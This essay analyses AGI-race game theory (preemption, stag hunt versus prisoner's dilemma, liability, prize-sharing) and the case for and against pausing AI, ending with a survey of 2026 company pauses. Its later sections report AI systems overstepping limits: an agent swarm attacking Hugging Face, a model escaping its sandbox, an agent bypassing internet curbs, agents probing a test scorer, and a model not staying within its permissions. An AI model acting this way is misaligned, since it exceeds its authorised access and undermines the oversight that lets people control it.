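
### Why a shared loss may not deter anyone

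Once the rival is sure to build, the advantage of building too is

[2.5 × (1 − p) − 100 × p] − [−5 × (1 − p) − 100 × p] = 7.5 × (1 − p).

The loss from ruin appears in both brackets, so it cancels. Building would be better even if ruin were worth −1,000,000, because holding back wouldn't make ruin less likely.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a continuous-time model around this cancellation. Two players race to deploy AGI, whose value V changes over time. The leader deploys first and pays a cost I. The chance that the AGI is safe, π, grows with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. If it isn't, each player loses D. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

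L = (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

F = S × πV − (1 − π) × D.

A player would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F, which means that

V > I/[(1 − 2S) × π].

D has dropped out. But leading has a positive expected value only if

V > [I + (1 − π) × D]/[(1 − S) × π].

Between these two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each player would deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second. For illustration, suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe:

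| Cost of ruin to each player | Leading beats following if V exceeds | Leading has a positive value if V exceeds | The two players gain overall if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Making ruin ten times as bad raises the second threshold without changing the first, which widens the range in which both players rush to deploy at a loss. The values in the last column are higher still because each of the two players loses D in ruin, and a leader ignores the other player's loss.

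Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking first becomes. In the AGI model, waiting doesn't keep the peace, because the rival deploys instead.

The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. If V = 25 and D = 100, leading is worth −10 and following is worth −20, but both players would get 0 if nobody ever deployed. Two players who trusted each other to wait would therefore both wait, as in the stag hunt. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should take the rival's acceleration as given. On that view, a worse disaster deters nobody, but it can still deter a player who thinks the rival might hold back. In the example with a 5% chance of ruin, raising the loss from ruin from 100 to 1,000 would lower the value of building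 alone from 4.5 to −40.5 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The thresholds also leave out what a player might gain by waiting for safer technology, because Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves this gain to later research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on the model, predicts that players who took the gain into account would deploy at a higher V if safety research were speeding up.

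### Believing that one's own AI is safer

A player who thinks the rival is more careless has a further reason to hurry. If S is zero, leading beats following when

V > [I − D × (π for oneself − π for the rival)]/(π for oneself).

With a deployment cost of 10 and D = 100, a player who gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's a 75% chance would deploy at an economic value of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If D were 200, the threshold would fall to zero, and the player would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to deploy before the rival. In this case, a worse disaster speeds up the race. Each player may believe it is the more careful one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

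Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would slow the race by itself. It might convince both players that ruin would be worse than they thought, but that belief either leaves the preemption threshold unchanged or, for a player who distrusts the rival's safety, can lower it. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

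### Liability and prize-sharing

One way to change the payoffs is to make the leader liable for deploying unsafe AGI. The leader would deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment and lose it if the AGI had no independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any disaster because nobody could collect it after human extinction.

In Tan's formula, a liability of K adds (1 − π) × K to the leader's expected cost. A liability of 2D raises the preemption threshold to the point at which the two players gain overall. With D = 100, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. In the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe, whereas under the proposal the leader loses the deposit after any uncertified deployment. If the leader were certain to pay, a penalty of 40 would be enough to reach the same threshold.

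Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks smaller liabilities would still delay deployment somewhat and are suited to disasters that people would survive.

The other remedy is to raise S, the follower's share. The preemption threshold reaches the point at which the two players gain overall when

S = (1 − π) × D/[I + 2 × (1 − π) × D].

This is 40% for D = 100 and about 49% for D = 1,000. With an equal split, the leader pays for deployment and gets no more than the follower, so nobody has a reason to be first.

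Prize-sharing also works in the simpler example. If the two countries agree to split the proceeds equally, a sole builder's 10 and the other country's −5 become 2.5 each. At a 5% chance of ruin, building and holding back are each worth −2.6 if the rival builds. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0 and building is worth −2.6. Holding back therefore dominates, even though the technology is as dangerous as before. But the winner would have to honour the agreement after gaining the power to break it.

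### Slower development or none

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that either game is possible.

In the model, one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each country can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because the danger is greater.

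Accelerating gains a country (0.5 − x) × (A − B) if its rival accelerates, and c less than that if its rival doesn't. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is larger. For example, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, the left side is 20. A cost of 10 makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 30 makes it a stag hunt.

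Restraint in this model means developing AGI at a normal pace, whereas in the first example it means that nobody builds AGI and the danger disappears. Because AGI arrives either way here, c is only the extra danger from haste. Someone who thinks AGI would be almost as dangerous at a normal pace should use a small c, however high they put the total risk. They could consistently regard an agreement to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement not to build as a stag hunt.

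Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. In the case with c = 10, each round without AGI might bring each country 5 if neither accelerates and 3 if both do, while a country that accelerates alone gets 6. Keeping to the normal pace is then better than accelerating first if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round (105 against about 82), but worse if the chance is 80% (about 61 against about 67).

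So restraint may be possible even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but it becomes harder to sustain when AGI seems close. The threat of retaliation also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

### How likely ruin has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a stronger conclusion because it compares building with not building at all. In its model, winning the race is as good as losing it is bad. The race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of ruin exceeds

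(value of winning)/(value of winning + loss from ruin).

If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of ruin was well above 50%, but on this formula a 50% threshold would mean ruin was only as bad as winning was good. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and argues that an agreement with China should therefore be possible in game-theoretic terms.

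The title overstates the result, because the model still gives a prisoner's dilemma at lower probabilities. The threshold also depends on how much leaders want to win. One reader of the essay points out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10 in the first example, the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 50%.

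Winning may also be worth less than it seems. An April 2026 post from AI Impacts compares the race to cities competing to pull Trojan horses through their gates, when nobody knows whether a horse contains treasure or enemy agents. If winning were worth only 2, the threshold would be about 2%.

### The assumptions behind the Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue, for three reasons, that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

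Racing could lead to war. A superintelligence that could defeat any army might also destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the United States finished the project. If the rival could steal the work instead, the United States would lose its lead. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent an attack or theft, because such a large project would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

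The second is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous if nobody controlled it.

Finally, the winning country might lose its own freedom. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, which could make a coup much easier.

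Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, since each would rather both hold back than race, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Their reasoning depends on these dangers outweighing the benefits of winning against a rival that holds back. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so someone who thinks all three dangers are small could still conclude that states face a prisoner's dilemma.

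### How much trust restraint requires

In a stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If the chance of ruin is 20%, building is better than holding back by 6 if the rival builds, and worse by 12 if the rival holds back. Holding back is better if the chance that the rival holds back is more than 6/18, or one third.

The required confidence depends heavily on how bad losing the race would be. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that regards both outcomes as equally bad will build, because building cuts the chance of such an outcome from 20% to 10%.

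The table shows what happens in the two-country example if losing the race is worth −100, as bad as ruin, instead of −5. If both countries build and there is no ruin, each then expects −45.

| Chance of ruin | Confidence needed if losing is worth −5 | Confidence needed if losing is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 98% |
| 20% | 33% | 79% |
| 50% | 8% | 38% |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly observes that fear of losing doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear can make cooperation so hard to reach that both sides race anyway, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

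Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table fits their explanation only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a country needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. Someone who thinks a sole winner would gain much more, or that losing would be much worse than a race, would need better inspections.

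Inspections also have to reveal enough to show compliance without exposing military secrets, a trade-off Katzke and Futerman take from arms control research. They think inspections could do both under a treaty limited to superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that other countries could observe and that a country could keep separate from its military systems. They acknowledge that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

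Tan is less optimistic about the final stage. A country can safely take its time if monitoring shows that its rival is years from deployment, but a lagging country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

### When racing raises the risk

So far the chance of ruin has been the same whether one country builds or both do. A race might make both countries careless, or two systems might be more dangerous than one. In the original example, suppose a sole builder causes ruin with a 20% chance, and the chance is q if both build. Building when the rival builds is then worth

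2.5 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 2.5 − 102.5 × q.

If the rival builds, holding back is worth −24, which is better than building if q is above about 26%. Holding back is also better if the rival holds back, so above that threshold it now dominates, and a country should hold back even if it knows that its rival will build.

This is a fairly small increase. If each country's system had an independent 20% chance of causing ruin, the total chance would be 36% when both built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rules out this added risk by assuming that only the winner's AI matters, because the winner can stop any later system. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's haste creates as much danger as two countries' haste, and list this assumption among the model's limitations. In Tan's basic model, the chance of ruin is the same whichever player deploys, and only the first deployment counts.

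Whether holding back dominates therefore depends largely on how much danger a second builder adds. A close competitor might add a great deal by forcing the leader to cut its testing short, while a small country whose project wouldn't affect the leader's pace might add almost none.

War would also add to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Besides building or holding back, countries can also sabotage each other. In Root's model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotaging the other is each country's dominant choice in a single round.

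### Rivals who disagree or are unequal

The two countries may disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts the chance of ruin at 5% and the other at 20%. Building dominates for the first country. The second would prefer to hold back, but if it knows what the first believes, it will expect the first to build and will build too. By their own estimates, the first country then expects a payoff of −2.6 and the second −18, so both would gain from an agreement not to build.

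To keep that agreement, the second country only needs assurance that the first will comply. The first needs a reason not to cheat, such as a penalty of more than 4.5 for building alone or evidence that the risk is above 9.1%. The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same view of the risks and benefits, and Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation requires this view to be common knowledge, so it isn't enough for each government to be privately worried.

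*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) considers two rival countries with unequal chances of winning. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a country that pauses removes its own risk but slows its progress. Both countries pause if catastrophe is bad enough. Otherwise, they may face a stag hunt or a race that neither can safely leave, and a race is most likely when they are nearly level.

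In another case, only the leader pauses. It expects to win even at a slower pace, so it has little reason to accept the danger. The country behind races because it sees the pause as its best chance to catch up. Assurances that the leader will keep its side of an agreement wouldn't change that choice. To stop the race, the leader would have to make winning less valuable to the country behind, or convince that country that catastrophe would be worse than it thinks.

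## Arguments for and against pausing AI

"Pausing AI" can mean anything from a company keeping one model off the market to a worldwide ban on research, and people who argue about it often have different pauses in mind. Four questions help to compare their arguments: which step would be irreversible, what people would learn before taking it, what dangers would continue in the meantime, and whether people could later end the pause or undo the deployment.

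### What a pause would stop

A developer can pause training, internal use or public release.

| Pause on | Step it postpones | What developers can still study | Danger that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Creating a more capable model | Existing models | Misuse or theft of existing models |
| Internal use | Letting a new model work on company systems or help build its successor | The new model in isolation | Theft of the new model |
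| Public release | Giving outsiders access | The new model at work inside the company | Harm from training, testing and internal use |

A company can fairly easily undo a public release if it runs the model on its own computers, since it can cut off access. But if it publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't have prevented the incident that did most to start the debate of 2026, because the harm came before any release. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported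 that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

### Who would pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares three kinds of pause.

A leading company could pause and use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. However, leading companies are currently ahead by a few months at most, and the pause can't outlast the lead unless competitors agree to stop too.

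A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of pointless bureaucracy, of development moving to the military, and of a coup by the people in charge. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A government could instead permit AGI once it met certain safety standards, but he doubts that anyone could define sensible standards precisely enough.

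An international prohibition with effective inspections and no military exemption would avoid some of these problems. But it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it might become permanent, and the system that enforced it might lead towards a global totalitarian state. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

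### Fourteen ways a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. They fall into four groups:

| Source of the harm | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The campaign | Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility. Governments realise how important AI is and compete harder. Some campaigners turn to violence, or the debate becomes too polarised for careful policy. AI companies close ranks and marginalise safety researchers. |
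| Gaps or bad design | Rules add paperwork without reducing the real risks. Development moves underground or to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security moves it to the military. Countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. |
| A pause that holds | A recession makes people pessimistic and quarrelsome. People remain exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce. Enforcement makes governments more totalitarian. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends. |
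| Bad timing | The pause comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it would help. A brief pause turns into a permanent ban. |

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these, and he accepts that a failed campaign might still do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety work.

People could correct most of these failures. Legislators can repeal bad rules, and economies recover from recessions. A totalitarian government, a major war, a permanent ban and an uncontrolled burst of progress after the pause would be much harder to correct, so arguments against pausing that appeal to irreversibility should focus on those. Critics also shouldn't count all fourteen failures against every proposal, because some rule out others. For example, a ban that drives development to other countries won't rid the world of advanced AI.

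### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the broadest pause. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

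They regard superintelligence as almost certain to kill everyone, and on that assumption a short pause for testing would achieve very little. Take the running example, in which a safe technology yields 10 in each of two periods and a dangerous one costs 60, but make the chance of danger 95% instead of 20%. Deploying now is then worth 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 60 = −56. Suppose people wait one period for a test that catches dangers with probability d and gives no false alarms. Deploying after a pass is worthwhile only if

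0.05 × 10 > 0.95 × (1 − d) × 60,

so the test would have to catch more than 99.1% of dangers. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a test was this good before anyone had built the kind of system it was meant for.

Waiting also gives up little at a 95% risk, because there is only a 5% chance of getting the benefits. By Binder's rule, if the background risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should keep waiting as long as safety work removes more than about 0.05% of the remaining deployment risk each year.

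The ban's breadth makes one of the failures Bostrom describes less likely, a burst of progress when the ban ends. If nobody may improve chips or algorithms either, less of a backlog builds up. But policing research and hardware everywhere would take more intrusive enforcement, and a more complete ban might be harder to end.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumed 95% chance of danger. If the chance were 20%, the test would have to catch only two thirds of dangers to justify waiting for it, and an indefinite ban would give up a technology that is probably safe.

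Another argument for stopping doesn't need near-certainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough and the driver has to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 would cut it by about 70%. That would save a driver who could see the edge from a short way off, but not one who could see nothing. The case for slowing down rather than stopping therefore assumes that there will be some warning before an AI disaster. Those who want to stop still have to explain what would make the dangers easier to see during a pause.

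### Slowing down without stopping

In September, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down AI development for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

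He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. The essay's stated goal is "pacing the frontier", a phrase it links to a 2026 open letter of the same name.

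The essay's most persuasive argument is about what people would learn during a pause. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent. He compares studying their risks to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can do these things, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's timing models support a late pause for much the same reason.

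Anthropic couldn't provide an extra year or two alone, because no company's lead is that long. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) therefore outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.

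The proposed speed limit is a waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits would total 84 days under Anthropic's voluntary rule and about 12 to 18 months under the proposed law, so only the law would come close to the time Amodei says he wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

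Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if the company came to think otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China doesn't join. He asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that bound everyone. This seems the right question, because a rival's progress is one danger that continues during a one-sided pause but not during a shared one. The case against a shared pause therefore has to rest on AI's benefits and on the belief that AI can be made safe. According to thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he holds that belief or why Anthropic would find out in time if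 it were false.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause. In an essay at the end of November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

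OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article also reports that OpenAI proposes no way to enforce the limits.

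Governments have been less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. China has little reason to join a pause designed to keep it behind. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development.

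### Would people have delayed the industrial revolution?

Some supporters of a pause argue from option value. They say people should take more time before training the most powerful systems, because advanced AI will probably change the world irreversibly and people are still learning about it.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that this argument proves too much. Large changes tend to be harder to reverse than small ones, so the argument seems to be that people should generally delay large changes to keep their options open. That rule would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. Nobody in 1750 could have proved that factories and steam engines would turn out well, and a long delay would have left generations in poverty.

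Supporters of a pause have two replies. One is that we know only in hindsight that the industrial revolution went well, so caution might have been reasonable at the time. The other is that people in the eighteenth century couldn't have used the extra time, because they wouldn't have known what to study. The second reply is stronger, since waiting would then have had no quasi-option value. Supporters who make it also have to say what researchers would study during a pause, as Amodei tries to do.

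Another difference is that early industrialists could usually recover from their mistakes. A badly designed boiler might kill people nearby, but engineers could then build a better one. Barnett's comparison is therefore persuasive for most uses of AI, but much less so for a first system that might permanently escape human control.

The size of the gain matters too. One supporter of a pause claims that making the best future 2% more likely is far more important than reaching it ten years sooner. Suppose a ten-year pause raises the chance of that future from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, and other futures have negligible value. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the delay reduces the expected value by about 1%, so it is worthwhile. If the risk is 1% a year, the delay reduces it by nearly 10% and isn't worthwhile. The delay also looks harmful on balance to someone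 who counts only people alive today, because about 8% of them would die during those ten years.

### When a pause never ends

Opponents of a pause also fear that it would last forever. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains how this could happen even if nobody intended it. People who have set a launch date might postpone it each time it arrives, just as someone who has decided to swim may keep putting off getting into the cold water.

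The same thing could happen without any weakness of will. Suppose the people in charge are never very old or very ill, so waiting a few more decades suits them. By then, a new group with the same interests will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this where several developers could launch. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body that is free to choose the launch date.

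The fear can be put into a formula. Let p₀ be the chance that going ahead now leads to an existential catastrophe, p₁ the chance after a pause, and w the chance that the pause never ends. Let a successful launch be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a permanent ban v. Leaving aside other dangers during the pause, pausing is better if

(1 − w) × (1 − p₁) + w × v > 1 − p₀,

or, as long as launching after the pause would be better than a permanent ban, if

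w < (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁ − v).

| Risk now | Risk after a pause | Acceptable chance of a permanent ban if v = 0 | Acceptable chance if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | Anything below 100% |

In the column for v = 0, a permanent ban counts as being as bad as extinction, which is the most favourable assumption for opponents of a pause. Even so, someone who puts the present risk at 50%, and thinks a pause would halve it, should accept a one-in-three chance that the pause never ends. But if they put the risk at 5%, they have good reason to worry about a pause that is difficult to lift.

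People who think humanity could flourish without superintelligence will choose a high v. They can add that a later generation can lift any ban as long as civilisation survives, whereas extinction is permanent.

An expiry date would make a pause less likely to become permanent, because people would have to agree to continue it rather than agree to end it. They might still renew it every time.

### Option value and AI laws

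Opponents of early AI laws also appeal to option value. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares a regulator to a firm with an investment opportunity. The regulator can act now or wait until it knows more, so the benefits of a new law must outweigh the value of the flexibility lost by passing it. In this argument, passing the law is the irreversible step. Rinehart adds that waiting wouldn't leave AI unregulated, because the American federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to it, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

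Laws can be hard to change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 United States law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock too want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, but they think governments should meanwhile spend heavily on the ability to regulate it later, because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers.

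Suppose a clear warning comes two years before a serious disaster, and a competent regulator takes four years to build. A government that starts building when the warning comes will finish two years after the disaster, even though it was always legally free to act. Rinehart's argument leaves out this possibility.

Bullock (2026) starts with inexpensive measures for gathering information, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report on risks, and then recommends making it easier for governments to hire experts. Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation, and argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. A measure with a 5% chance of working is worth funding only if its benefits, when it works, are more than twenty times its cost. Many measures could meet this standard if the risk is as large as Winter and Bullock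 believe. But a large risk doesn't justify unlimited spending, since another billion dollars for a well-funded, well-staffed agency may change nothing.

Both sides think detection matters. Rinehart writes that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, and Bullock's reporting rules are meant for detection. The two sides disagree about whether existing institutions are good enough at detecting such risks.

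Bullock concedes that libertarians may see the plan as giving the government new powers and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them, and that people who want strict rules now will think it too weak. A reader of his article adds that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers. A government can also lose the ability to act after acquiring it. Another reader doubts that the expertise would last, since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission is no longer independent of the president.

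### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026.

| Company | What it paused | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training aimed at deployment | Paused for two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Paused in September, with no confirmed restart by early December |
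| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | Postponed from November to January |

OpenAI gave the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

The August pauses show that a company can stop training and restart within weeks, but not that it had solved the problem by then. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then paused again, more widely, and says it did so to carry out safety and security work "at a real competitive cost". Webtekno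 also lists unauthorised access to government websites among the incidents behind the pause, and reported around the beginning of December that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

On 26 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, the evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It examined what the agents had already done in the first incident and found that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This finding might have appeared without a pause, but the pause let people read it before OpenAI began its next large run.

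GPT-6.1 Astra is a simpler case of learning before an irreversible step. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI learned this without giving the public access. However, the model was already running inside the company, so shelving the release didn't remove the risks of internal use.

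Anthropic has reported the most about what it did with its extra time. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News reports that it also now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. This work is useful, but the number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. The work also concerns the security of the company's systems, not whether its next model will behave as intended.

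Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where false statements carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence, but thezvi reports that the laboratories haven't given them the promised full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

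A company can also reverse a promise to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The remaining policy is much like the pause by a leading company that Bostrom describes. Anthropic later postponed its training run although no pledge required it to. The promise was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do, which matters to anyone who supports deployment now because developers have promised to stop later.

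A leading AI company seems to lose ground when it pauses. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. If so, a company that paused for the year or two Amodei wants would fall behind well before the pause ended, unless its rivals paused too.

These pauses are weak evidence about a long or global one. All of them were partial, so nobody has seen how large a backlog of better chips and algorithms would build up during a complete stop. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and Tech Trenches notes that it released new models as late as 9 November. None of the pauses depended on a rival keeping an agreement or on inspectors finding a hidden data centre.

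Pauses by individual companies are an especially poor guide to whether a long pause would end. A company that stops training falls behind its competitors, which gives it a strong reason to start again. That reason would be much weaker under a worldwide ban, because no competitor would be pulling ahead. OpenAI's quick restart in August is therefore very weak evidence about whether governments would ever lift such a ban.
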